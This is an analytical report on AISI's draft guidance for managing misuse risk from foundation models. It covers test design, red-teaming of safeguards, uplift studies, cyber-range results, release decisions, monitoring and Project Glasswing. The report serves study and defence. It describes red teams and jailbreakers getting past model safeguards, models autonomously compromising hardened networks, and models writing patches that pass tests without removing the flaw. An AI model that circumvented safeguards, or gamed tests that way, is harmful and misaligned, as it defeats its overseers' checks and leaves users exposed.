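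The evaluation budget also affects the results, because more money buys more attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at each independent attempt, it has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Reporting only the 5% would understate the risk for a task like finding a software flaw on the attacker's own computer, where failed attempts do no harm and success is easy to recognize. Against a closely monitored network, the first failure might alert the defenders, so the 5% would be more relevant. AISI suggests recording what each evaluation costs, setting the budget near what the attacker would pay, and using the same budget for each model when comparing models.

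Contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the test, can also distort scores. Many cyber tests draw on published vulnerabilities and old competition puzzles, and solutions to both are online. The solutions may be in the model's training data, or the model may look them up during the test if it has internet access. This can make its score too high. If only the older model in a comparison has seen the answers, the new one will look weaker than it is. AISI recommends using private test sets and measuring how much of the test appears in the training data. Before training, developers should also remove material that contains "canary strings", unusual sequences of characters that benchmark publishers insert so that companies can find it.

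### Attacking the safeguards

The tests described so far measure what a model can do. Under the second practice, a red team tries to get past the model's safeguards. AISI's guidance for this is mostly meant to keep the team from failing because its task was unfair or because it had little reason to succeed.

The team needs a definite goal and a way to measure success. The goal may be a harmless substitute, but AISI specifies that it must be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm. Otherwise the team might fail at the substitute while an attacker could succeed at the real thing. The developer should choose people for their ability, including knowledge of the subject, and consider their independence, because members who would lose from an embarrassing result have a conflict of interest. AISI also recommends incentives for success and, where needed, a waiver of the company's terms of service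 and of legal liability, so that nobody holds back for fear of a lawsuit.

The developer then compares the team with the attacker it represents. Ten specialists might have two weeks for work that a criminal group could spend a year on, and they may have fewer computers. AISI suggests compensating for such gaps by making the job easier, for example by splitting a long task into parts or giving the team more access to the model than an outsider would get. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could learn.

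Red teams can work at several levels of access, from sending messages through a company's interface to holding the model's code and parameters. The useful result is the lowest level at which they succeed. A developer can also test the same model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. If a team fails even without safeguards, the developer can't tell from its failure with them whether the safeguards work. The developer should also consider how quickly it could fix a weakness once someone published it, because everyone may soon be able to use it.

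### What biological tests can show

The appendix on chemical and biological misuse applies these ideas to four common types of test.

| Test | Procedure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | The model answers hundreds or thousands of questions | Breadth of knowledge, and sometimes a clear lack of ability | Answering questions is unlike doing the work |
| Assistant task | The model gives guidance for a particular task and experts grade it | Whether the guidance looks accurate, complete and practical | Nobody has tried to follow it |
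| Expert assessment | Specialists explore the model in conversation | Concerns that the test designers did not foresee | Judgments vary between experts |
| Uplift study | People attempt a task with and without the model | How much the model changes what people achieve | Slow, expensive and sensitive to its design |

AISI suggests ways to make the cheaper tests more informative. Wrong options in a multiple-choice question should be plausible, since a model can otherwise reach the answer by elimination. Evaluators can check for this by asking a small sample of the same questions without options. Experts who grade written answers should generally not know whether a person or a model produced them. If the company wants to compare a model with human experts, it should give those experts good incentives and their usual tools, since a model can more easily outperform a tired expert who has no reference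 material.

Uplift studies provide the most direct evidence and come in three versions. The simplest covers tasks that people can do at a computer. A longer version has participants plan a whole scenario, from the first idea to the final step, without doing any physical work. In a full laboratory study, participants carry out harmless procedures that require skills similar to those an attacker would need. When results from different tests conflict, AISI recommends giving more weight to the more worrying one, because the worst mistake would be to conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

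The participants in an uplift study should resemble the people in the threat profile. AISI recommends testing their skills on the first day, since self-reports are unreliable, and giving them time to learn how to use the model. They should also have time for several attempts, because people often improve greatly after an initial failure. Researchers should look closely at the best performers, who could matter most even if they barely change the average, as when a model makes five participants competent but doesn't help the other 95.

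The comparison group is hard to set up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these evaluations, lists ways the comparison can go wrong. The group without a model normally has internet access, but search engines now include AI-generated answers. Participants can use a commercial chatbot at home, which is much easier than getting an experimental drug during a medical trial. Participants who know each other may also share what they have learned. All of these would make the groups more alike and the model's effect look smaller.

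### How many participants a study needs

AISI asks for enough participants to rule out effects that would be worrying. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group to distinguish a success rate *p*₁ from a success rate *p*₂:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The constant 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so one study in 20 would find a difference even if the model gave attackers no help. The constant 0.842 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%.

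If 20% of novices succeed without a model and 40% succeed with one, the average is 0.3, and the formula gives 3.25/0.04, or about 82 people per group. If the task is harder and the model raises success from 5% to 10%, the rate still doubles, but the gap is only five percentage points, and the study needs about 435 people per group. A doubling is therefore hardest to detect on difficult tasks, which matter most for severe harm.

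Cheating by the comparison group increases the number of people a study needs. If a quarter of that group in the easier example secretly used a model and benefited as much as the group given one, the comparison group's success rate would rise from 20% to 25%. The study would then need about 152 people per group instead of 82. In its comment, the Johns Hopkins Center proposes adding groups that use versions of the model with different safeguards, so that one study could also measure how well the safeguards work. Few other tests address that question, but each added group would require dozens or hundreds more people.

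*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats laboratory uplift studies as largely descriptive, a way to learn how people and models interact and where they fail. It concludes that no objective rule determines the best study size, though it prefers large studies to small ones. It also recommends that someone observe participants directly throughout, both for safety and to collect data, and estimates that the ethical review, experiments and analysis will take weeks to months. A small study of this kind can reveal how a model helps, but it cannot support a claim that the model does not help, which is the claim a developer preparing a release would most like to make.

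### Two trials with different results

Two papers from February 2026 illustrate the gap between work at a computer and work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. The preregistered main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

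The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no benefit, but its data are compatible with a model that makes success up to about 2.6 times as likely. By the formula above, groups of this size would have at least an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the success rate rose from 6.6% to about 23% or more. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against an enormous effect, but only weak evidence that the model doesn't double the success rate.

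The model group did better than the internet group on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among those who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the model group completed one basic task, compared with 63% of the internet group, and that difference was significant. This is one positive result among several comparisons, and it excludes about a sixth of the participants, but it suggests that a model can help with part of a procedure even when few people complete all of it.

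In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where novices worked only at computers, access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than accuracy. An accuracy of 17% is about 3.4 times an accuracy of 5%. On one benchmark the model made no clear difference, with the internet group scoring 0.58 and the model group 0.53. The researchers suspect this task was too easy because they gave everyone the key scientific paper instead of having them find it.

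The two results can both be right. A language model can read, plan and answer questions for a person, but the person still has to learn to handle equipment. A developer that ran only the computer study might overestimate the danger, as AISI warned could happen with cheaper tests. But a study that takes months will usually describe a model that its developer has already replaced. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

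### When models pass the hardest cyber test

Cyber tests are faster because the whole task takes place on computers. When AISI wrote the second draft, public benchmarks consisted mostly of capture-the-flag puzzles and individual vulnerabilities, and fewer simulated entire networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was already building such simulations, known as cyber ranges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the move away from puzzles happened because they lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

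One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network in 32 steps. In April 2026, the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish.

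By December the institute had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth.

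*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for its offices, network managers and researchers. Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no account on the company's systems, and was told only to gain administrative control of the research systems. The models devised and tested new attack techniques and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

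Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running on the network's computers, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. An important Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. Unlike most organizations' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

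Zorz reports that the institute expected that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human operator could improve the results. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. In the terms of Appendix C, it tested a model working alone in a computer environment and graded whether the model achieved a particular effect. The test was fairly close to the misuse task, though easier in some respects. It shows that a model can carry out a long attack on a hardened network without help, but not how often it would succeed if defenders fought back.

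#### Headroom

AISI advised evaluators to choose tests with headroom, meaning room for scores to rise, and with enough levels of difficulty to show gradual progress. Zero Energy now has no headroom on its main measure, because a stronger model could not score higher than 12 successes in 12 runs. That result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 74% to 100%. Only time and cost still separate the two models that solved the range. The range also gave little warning, because results went from complete failure to complete success with no intermediate score. The Last Ones gave more warning because it has 32 steps, so evaluators could see models getting further before any of them finished.

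The problem extends beyond one range. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that models were becoming too capable for the benchmarks built to measure them. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation, and evaluators should add defenders who respond during the attack. That would restore some room to measure improvement and correct the largest flaw in the existing ranges, although the results would then depend on the defenders' skill.

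Some difficult tests remain, such as FrontierCyber, a suite from the security company Irregular in which models have to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium, 39% of Hard and none of the Elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of the first three levels. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels don't reliably show which challenges are difficult for a model. This weakens the argument from easy tests to hard ones, because it depends on knowing which tests are easy and which are hard.

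As models fail less often at attack tasks, developers lose their best evidence that the models are safe. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said of the forthcoming Astra model that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time".

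#### Proxy models

The same results also show a problem with forecasts based on proxy models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model from the same company, would have been a natural proxy for GPT-6 Astra, but it would have led to a forecast of no successes on Zero Energy. A proxy works well when abilities rise smoothly from one model to the next. Here they did not, at least on a test that required every part of a long attack to succeed.

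Developers whose models trail the leading ones can still learn from those stronger models. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the UK institute found that models with downloadable weights trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on cyber ranges. The institute treated this as weaker evidence than its results on narrower tasks because it had tested fewer scenarios. It also may have slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tuned them for the tests. If the gap holds, these developers can study what people do with today's leading models and expect their own to have similar abilities before long.

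But a model can be weaker than a proxy and still be dangerous. An example in AISI's biological appendix is confusing on this point. Laboratory studies have found that model A provides "sufficient uplift" for a dangerous task, and the developer of model B concludes that B's risk is manageable because B scores much lower than A on related questions. The conclusion would follow if A's uplift had been too small to matter, and "sufficient" may be a slip for "insufficient". If A is dangerous, B's lower scores don't show that its risk is manageable.

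Government evaluators found a case of this kind in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 41 tasks involving the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, it never got the target to run code of its choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 looks well behind when judged only against those models, but TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed a simulated attack on a network and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations during the evaluation.

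## Safeguards, release decisions and monitoring in the misuse guidance

A developer's tests give it an estimate of how much its model could help an attacker and how well the safeguards hold. The developer then has to decide whether to release the model, to whom and in what form. Objectives 3, 5, 6 and 7 of AISI's AI 800-1 cover this decision and what follows it. Under them, the developer protects the model from theft, adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, chooses a form of release, watches for misuse and reports what it finds. A failure in an early step undermines the later ones. For example, a filter on a company's chatbot does not stop someone who has stolen the model and runs it on another computer.

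### Protecting the weights

AISI distinguishes unauthorized access from unauthorized use. A spy who copies a model's weights from a company's server has gained unauthorized access. A customer who tricks the company's chatbot into writing malicious software is engaged in unauthorized use, because the customer has permission to use the chatbot, but not for that purpose. AISI's main example of unauthorized use is jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.

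Model theft and misuse by customers need different defenses. Computer security keeps thieves out but doesn't affect what customers ask for. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps with customers, but a thief can retrain the model to comply. Some attacks combine elements of both, such as extraction, in which a customer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a copy on its answers. The customer's access is legitimate, but AISI deals with extraction under Objective 3, presumably because the attacker ends up with a model of similar ability.

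Objective 3 applies only to models whose theft would create or significantly increase misuse risk. The developer first estimates how likely theft is by considering who might want the model, how skilled they are, whether an employee might help them, and how well the developer follows existing security standards. It can also hire specialists to try to break in. AISI then recommends protections suited to the problem, such as controls that stop anyone from moving very large files out of the company and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. AISI points out in its cyber appendix that the people who most want a model for hacking may be skilled hackers themselves, including those who work for governments.

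AISI advises developers to build a model that relies on secrecy only if it is well guarded against theft. If a developer learns during development that the risk of theft has risen, AISI says it should adjust or halt the work until the risk is under control. This is among the firmest advice in the draft, and the reason for it is that a company cannot cancel a stolen copy of the weights. The advice is hard to apply because AISI does not specify how low the risk has to be.

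### The mitigations in Appendix B

Appendix B of the draft lists examples of mitigations in six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Improve the training | Remove dangerous material from the training data; train the model to refuse harmful requests; make it harder to undo that training; make the model "unlearn" harmful information |
| Detect and block misuse | Run classifiers (programs that label requests or answers as harmful), with human review; suspend users |
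| Limit access | Restrict risky features to trusted users; withdraw a model or return to an earlier version; log what employees do with it |
| Release in stages | Offer the model as an online service before publishing its weights; start with a small audience |
| Work with others | Help fix weaknesses in infrastructure; improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Stop development | Change the plan or delay the model if other measures are not enough |

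Only some of these measures still work after a model is stolen. The Frontier Model Forum has a separate category for methods that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, such as filtering its training data. A thief would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. Classifiers and account suspensions work only while the company runs the model. DNA screening doesn't depend on the model, so it can stop an attacker who has got past every other safeguard.

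AISI titles the last group "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk", but under that title it recommends only that the developer consider significant changes to its plan, including a delay if necessary.

AISI warns that safeguards are brittle, that their effectiveness varies widely, and that few techniques exist for checking whether they would be adequate in real conditions. It therefore wants developers to have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. Safeguards also have drawbacks, since a classifier that scans every conversation reduces privacy, and access restrictions keep out researchers as well as criminals.

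Companies have responded to the brittleness by combining safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this as "defence-in-depth". Suppose refusal training and a separate filter each stop 90% of harmful requests. If the two fail independently, only 1% get past both. But if half of the requests that get past the model's refusal training also get past the filter, 5% get through.

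Attackers can also keep trying. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the company suspends an account after ten blocked requests, that chance falls to about 10% per account. Account suspensions can therefore matter as much as a better filter if attackers can't easily open new accounts.

Layering has helped, but it has not solved the problem. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, a summary of the same review, safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026 by an AI governance research organization, covers five current practices:

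- filtering data before training
- further training afterwards
- monitoring
- access control
- evaluation before release

The first four correspond closely to groups in Appendix B. GovAI includes evaluation because its results help developers design safeguards and set release conditions, whereas AISI treats evaluation as a separate objective.

Cyber misuse is especially hard to block because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. An attacker can pretend to be a programmer who wants to fix flaws in code, or ask for several harmless commands that do damage only in combination. AISI accepts that developers may be unable to block all such requests without blocking legitimate work. It suggests looking at patterns in an account's use over time, although a security researcher's account may look much like a criminal's. Sometimes a developer doesn't need to judge the user's intent.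 A visible mark on AI-generated videos of people, for instance, makes them less useful for fraud but does little harm to most other uses.

### From a test result to a release decision

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A developer can add a *margin of safety* to its estimate of this risk, because attackers may learn new ways to use the model or get around its safeguards after release. AISI recommends considering a larger margin when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain.

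Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at finding software flaws. The company estimates that, without safeguards, the model would add $40 million a year to the harm from cybercrime. Red-team results suggest that the safeguards would prevent 70% of this, which leaves $12 million. The company also puts the chance of theft at 2% a year. If a thief published the weights, the safeguards would no longer work, so theft adds about 2% × $40 million = $0.8 million. The residual risk of a full release is $12.8 million a year.

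The $12.8 million figure is below the company's limit of $15 million. But the red team had only two weeks, so the company adds a 50% margin of safety, which raises the figure to $19.2 million and puts it over the limit. The company could delay the release until better filters prevent 90% of the harm. Or it could release the model now to vetted security teams only, which it expects to eliminate 95% of the misuse that would otherwise get past the safeguards.

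| Invented option | Harm from users | Harm from theft | Residual risk | With 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | $12.0 million | $0.8 million | $12.8 million | $19.2 million |
| Full release after a delay | $4.0 million | $0.8 million | $4.8 million | $7.2 million |
| Limited release now | $0.6 million | $0.8 million | $1.4 million | $2.1 million |

Both alternatives are within the limit. AISI recommends considering low-risk forms of release that provide evidence from real use, so the company might begin with the vetted teams and compare their experience with its forecasts. It could then open the model to everyone when the better filters are ready. Theft makes up more than half of the residual risk during the limited release, so better security would reduce that risk more than better filters.

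The result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented 60% of the harm instead of 70%, users would cause $16 million in harm, and a full release would exceed the limit even without a margin. The share of harm that safeguards prevent is also one of the hardest figures to measure.

### No fixed point at which release must stop

The company in the example held back because of a limit it had set itself. AISI lets each developer choose its own limit and specifies no number or level of ability at which a developer must not release a model.

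The first draft was somewhat stricter, although it had no common limit either. In July 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) asked each developer to define a risk threshold for every threat profile and to consider modifying, delaying or canceling a release if its risk was too high. In the second draft, AISI dropped the instruction to define thresholds and removed canceling from the options. A developer can now justify a release as within its "risk tolerances" without having written down a limit beforehand.

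The main argument for a limit is that a company close to a launch has a strong incentive to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. A limit it published a year earlier is harder to ignore, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it. Such limits are also practical, since leading companies already have them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes company frameworks built around "enabling capability thresholds", meaning abilities that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards.

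A template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example of a specific written limit. A company using it considers its model safe with respect to catastrophic risk if three conditions hold: the model is behind the leading models of early 2024 in general ability, it scores substantially lower than those models and human experts on inexpensive tests of dangerous abilities, and the company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data. A company can apply these conditions without estimating harm in dollars. They are useful mainly for clearing weaker models, so a company at the frontier would need a different limit.

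Critics of fixed limits argue that nobody can yet measure misuse risk well enough to enforce them. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, asked AISI to acknowledge that current measurement is limited and to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer. A limit could also be too low, which would keep useful models from the public, or too high, which would give companies an official excuse to release dangerous ones.

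This is a good reason for NIST not to set a single limit in dollars or deaths. It is a weaker reason for dropping the request that each developer set its own, because a developer can base its limit on test results and revise it as the tests improve. Someone would still have to check that developers keep to their limits. The Australian department reports that twelve companies published safety frameworks in 2025, but that implementation can be mixed and outsiders struggle to verify the commitments. Legislators may eventually settle part of the question. IISD, a policy institute, notes in its summary of the 2026 edition of the international report that some risk-management practices are becoming legal requirements in a few places.

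### Monitoring and incident response

After release, the developer can compare its estimates with what people do. AISI recommends automated systems for detecting misuse, with regular red-team exercises to test whether attackers can evade them. It also recommends working with cloud providers, other platforms and law enforcement, since a single company sees only part of what an attacker does. For models whose weights anyone can download, the developer can't observe most use and has to rely on reports from others.

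AISI suggests detecting misuse in tiers, with inexpensive automated checks first and human review of whatever they flag. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 involve serious misuse. A classifier that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would be misuse. A second, more expensive classifier that keeps 90% of the real cases and clears 99% of the false alarms would leave about 186 conversations, of which 86 are misuse. People can review that many, and they read far fewer private conversations. However, the company would miss 14 cases a day instead of five.

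The developer should also decide in advance who handles an incident and how to respond to plausible new kinds of misuse, for example by strengthening a safeguard, restricting an account or withdrawing the model. AISI suggests drills for severe risks. If the developer can no longer withdraw a model because others have copies, it should at least have a plan for applying what it learns to the next one.

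#### Outside researchers

People outside a company often find weaknesses that its own staff missed, but looking for them can be risky because a researcher who tests a jailbreak may be breaking the terms of service. AISI therefore recommends a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how to report a flaw, when the researcher may make it public and how the company will respond. It also recommends a safe harbor policy, in which the company promises not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the disclosure policy.

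The second promise may be harder to keep than the first, because an automated system that recognizes a jailbreak can't reliably tell whether the user is acting in good faith. It may suspend a researcher's account before anyone at the company reviews the case. One solution is to vet researchers first. AISI suggests giving vetted researchers access to versions of a model with fewer safeguards, which would also let them study what the model can do once the safeguards fail.

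AISI also recommends paying bounties to people who find and report flaws, as software companies have long done for ordinary security bugs. It recommends protecting and rewarding employees and contractors who raise concerns, and having a formal process for dealing with those concerns promptly.

#### Public reports

Under Objective 7, the developer publishes a transparency report and updates it regularly, for example with each major new version of a model. The report covers how the developer tested the model, what it found, which safeguards it uses, how it made its decisions and what businesses building on the model should do. Some details would help attackers, so AISI advises sharing as much as possible about the safeguards without making them ineffective. The developer can give more sensitive information to a smaller group, such as national security authorities.

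The developer should also report verified cases of misuse, in a standard format, to incident databases and other developers. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) included a request for an incident reporting mechanism. In the second draft, each developer defines which events it will report. One company might report every attempt at fraud and another only the successful ones, so readers could not tell from the totals which model people misuse more.

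### Staged release and Project Glasswing

In its cyber appendix, AISI suggests that if a model is strong at finding software flaws, its developer should give it to verified organizations first, so they can find and fix some flaws before attackers get the model. But AISI warns that organizations take time to adopt new tools, that slow patching is a known problem, and that many old systems can no longer receive patches.

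Anthropic has since tried this on a large scale with Project Glasswing, whose launch the Cloud Security Alliance dates to 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, explained that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It also reported that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

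Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
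| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger and found 217 flaws marked fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and 193 that Anthropic had yet to report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's total of 629 fixes is higher because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products.

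The higher count better measures how many patches exist, but it is still only about 12% of the reported flaws, partly because many reports are new. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries appeared after early September, and software companies conventionally allow 90 days before publishing a flaw. But maintainers already had about 2,100 reports by then, and the number marked fixed rose by only 15 over the next eight weeks.

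People could not check and fix flaws as fast as the model found them. Anthropic acknowledged in May that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly, and that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. It later sent thousands of reports without independent review, some at the maintainers' request, which left maintainers with more of the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 when Poireault wrote about them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

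AI has not yet removed this bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two advanced models to patch six serious vulnerabilities under varying conditions. Both had low success rates, often fixing only some of the vulnerable code or writing a patch that passed the tests without removing the cause. Results are better when an organization controls its own code. Anthropic reported that business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and said they were fast largely because they were fixing their own software.

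So far, the unpatched flaws have not led to a wave of attacks. VulnCheck had tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that it could attribute to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or keeping the model and the details of the flaws private may have worked, since the count covers only flaws that are already public. The data don't show which explanation is right.

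A head start for defenders also lasts only until attackers can get a similar model. That may take about seven months, which is how far downloadable models lag on cyber ranges. Seven months after Glasswing began, more than 4,400 of the reported flaws had no known patch. At the average pace since the launch, about 21 patches a week, fixing them all would take roughly four years. It should take less time than that, because some of the reports are mistaken and the pace may improve.

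Glasswing is therefore evidence for AISI's recommendation in the case of companies that can repair their own products, and for its warning about slow patching in the case of open-source software. A developer planning a similar release could base the length of each stage on how many serious flaws defenders have fixed, and pay people to check reports and write patches. AISI recommends working with security professionals to fix flaws before a wider release, but it does not suggest how many fixes would be enough. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reported in October that Anthropic had widened access, merging Glasswing with its program for verified security professionals and offering three levels of access.

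## What public comments asked for and what the second draft changed

AISI took public comments on the July 2024 draft of AI 800-1 until 9 September and on the January 2025 draft until 15 March. According to NIST, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. Respondents included trade associations, supporters of open models, civil rights groups, biosecurity specialists and people worried about catastrophic risk, and much of their advice conflicted.

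AISI kept its seven objectives in the second draft but reworded every one of them.

| | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk |
| 2 | Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk |
| 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
| 4 | Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments |
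| 5 | Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments |
| 6 | Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse |
| 7 | Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices |

Some of these edits only shorten a title, but the changes to Objectives 3 and 5 relate to disputes. The main text grew from 17 pages to 21, but most of the new material is in three appendices on test design, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse.

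### Whether anyone can measure misuse risk

AISI's first draft listed seven difficulties in identifying and measuring misuse risk, then recommended practices that depend on measuring it. SIIA (2024) welcomed the list but objected that no technical guidance or formal standards yet existed for meeting the objectives. It added that this lack affects a company's ability to decide how much risk to tolerate. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, complained that AISI was asking developers to apply safety protocols that did not exist. It wanted AISI to recommend research into those protocols instead.

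SIIA pointed out that legislators had begun to write NIST guidance into law, for example in Colorado's AI act. Developers can ignore voluntary guidance that they find impossible to follow, but if a regulator made AI 800-1 compulsory, they might have to take measurements that nobody knows how to take.

Some civil society groups agreed with industry about the problem. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society (2024), a civil liberties group and a research institute, wrote that AISI presented its objectives "as if these uncertainties don't exist". They also pointed out a difficulty missing from AISI's list: methods for building safeguards were as undeveloped as methods for testing them. They wanted developers to explain how uncertain their results were and add qualitative judgments to the numbers, rather than wait for better science. They also wanted developers to ask outside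 experts to help interpret ambiguous results, which a company's own staff have an incentive to find reassuring.

Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), five researchers writing in a personal capacity for GovAI, also wanted more guidance, even though the science is immature. They warned that a model may have memorized a test's answers, and that users may fail to draw out or benefit from an ability the model has. They recommended checking tests and risk estimates against uplift studies and evidence from real use. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, asked for stronger guidance on reproducible tests and third-party testing. METR asked for more guidance on elicitation and robust safeguards.

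For a voluntary document, the case for giving imperfect advice is stronger than SIIA's objection, because companies will decide whether to release their models even if they lack good measurements. The objection would carry more weight against a law.

AISI met many of these requests in the second draft. It added its caveat that some objectives may not be fully achievable, and advised developers to account for the immaturity of some measurements. It added "underdeveloped and brittle" safeguards to its list of challenges, filling the gap the two civil society groups had noticed. It also recommended comparing test results with how people use proxy models in the real world, which is close to what Schuett and colleagues had proposed. On elicitation, AISI had called in the first draft for testing systems "reasonably optimized" for the task, but in the second it told developers to "maximize" performance.

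SIIA wanted practices without technical guidance to be labeled "aspirational", but AISI did not add the label. The first draft had defined each objective as "an aspirational outcome", and AISI changed this in the second to "a target outcome", which sounds more achievable.

AISI also made its advice on red teams less demanding. Under the first draft, a developer arguing that attackers were unlikely to succeed had to verify that a well-resourced red team had failed. Under the second, the developer only evaluates whether such a team can succeed. AISI had first told developers to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent". The second draft lists independence as one factor to consider, alongside subject knowledge and diversity of perspectives. The two civil society groups had asked for more expertise and diversity on red teams, but not for less independence. In the next round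 of comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) asked AISI to encourage the use of independent experts throughout the process, including in threat profiles and test design.

### Whether developers of open-weight models can follow the guidance

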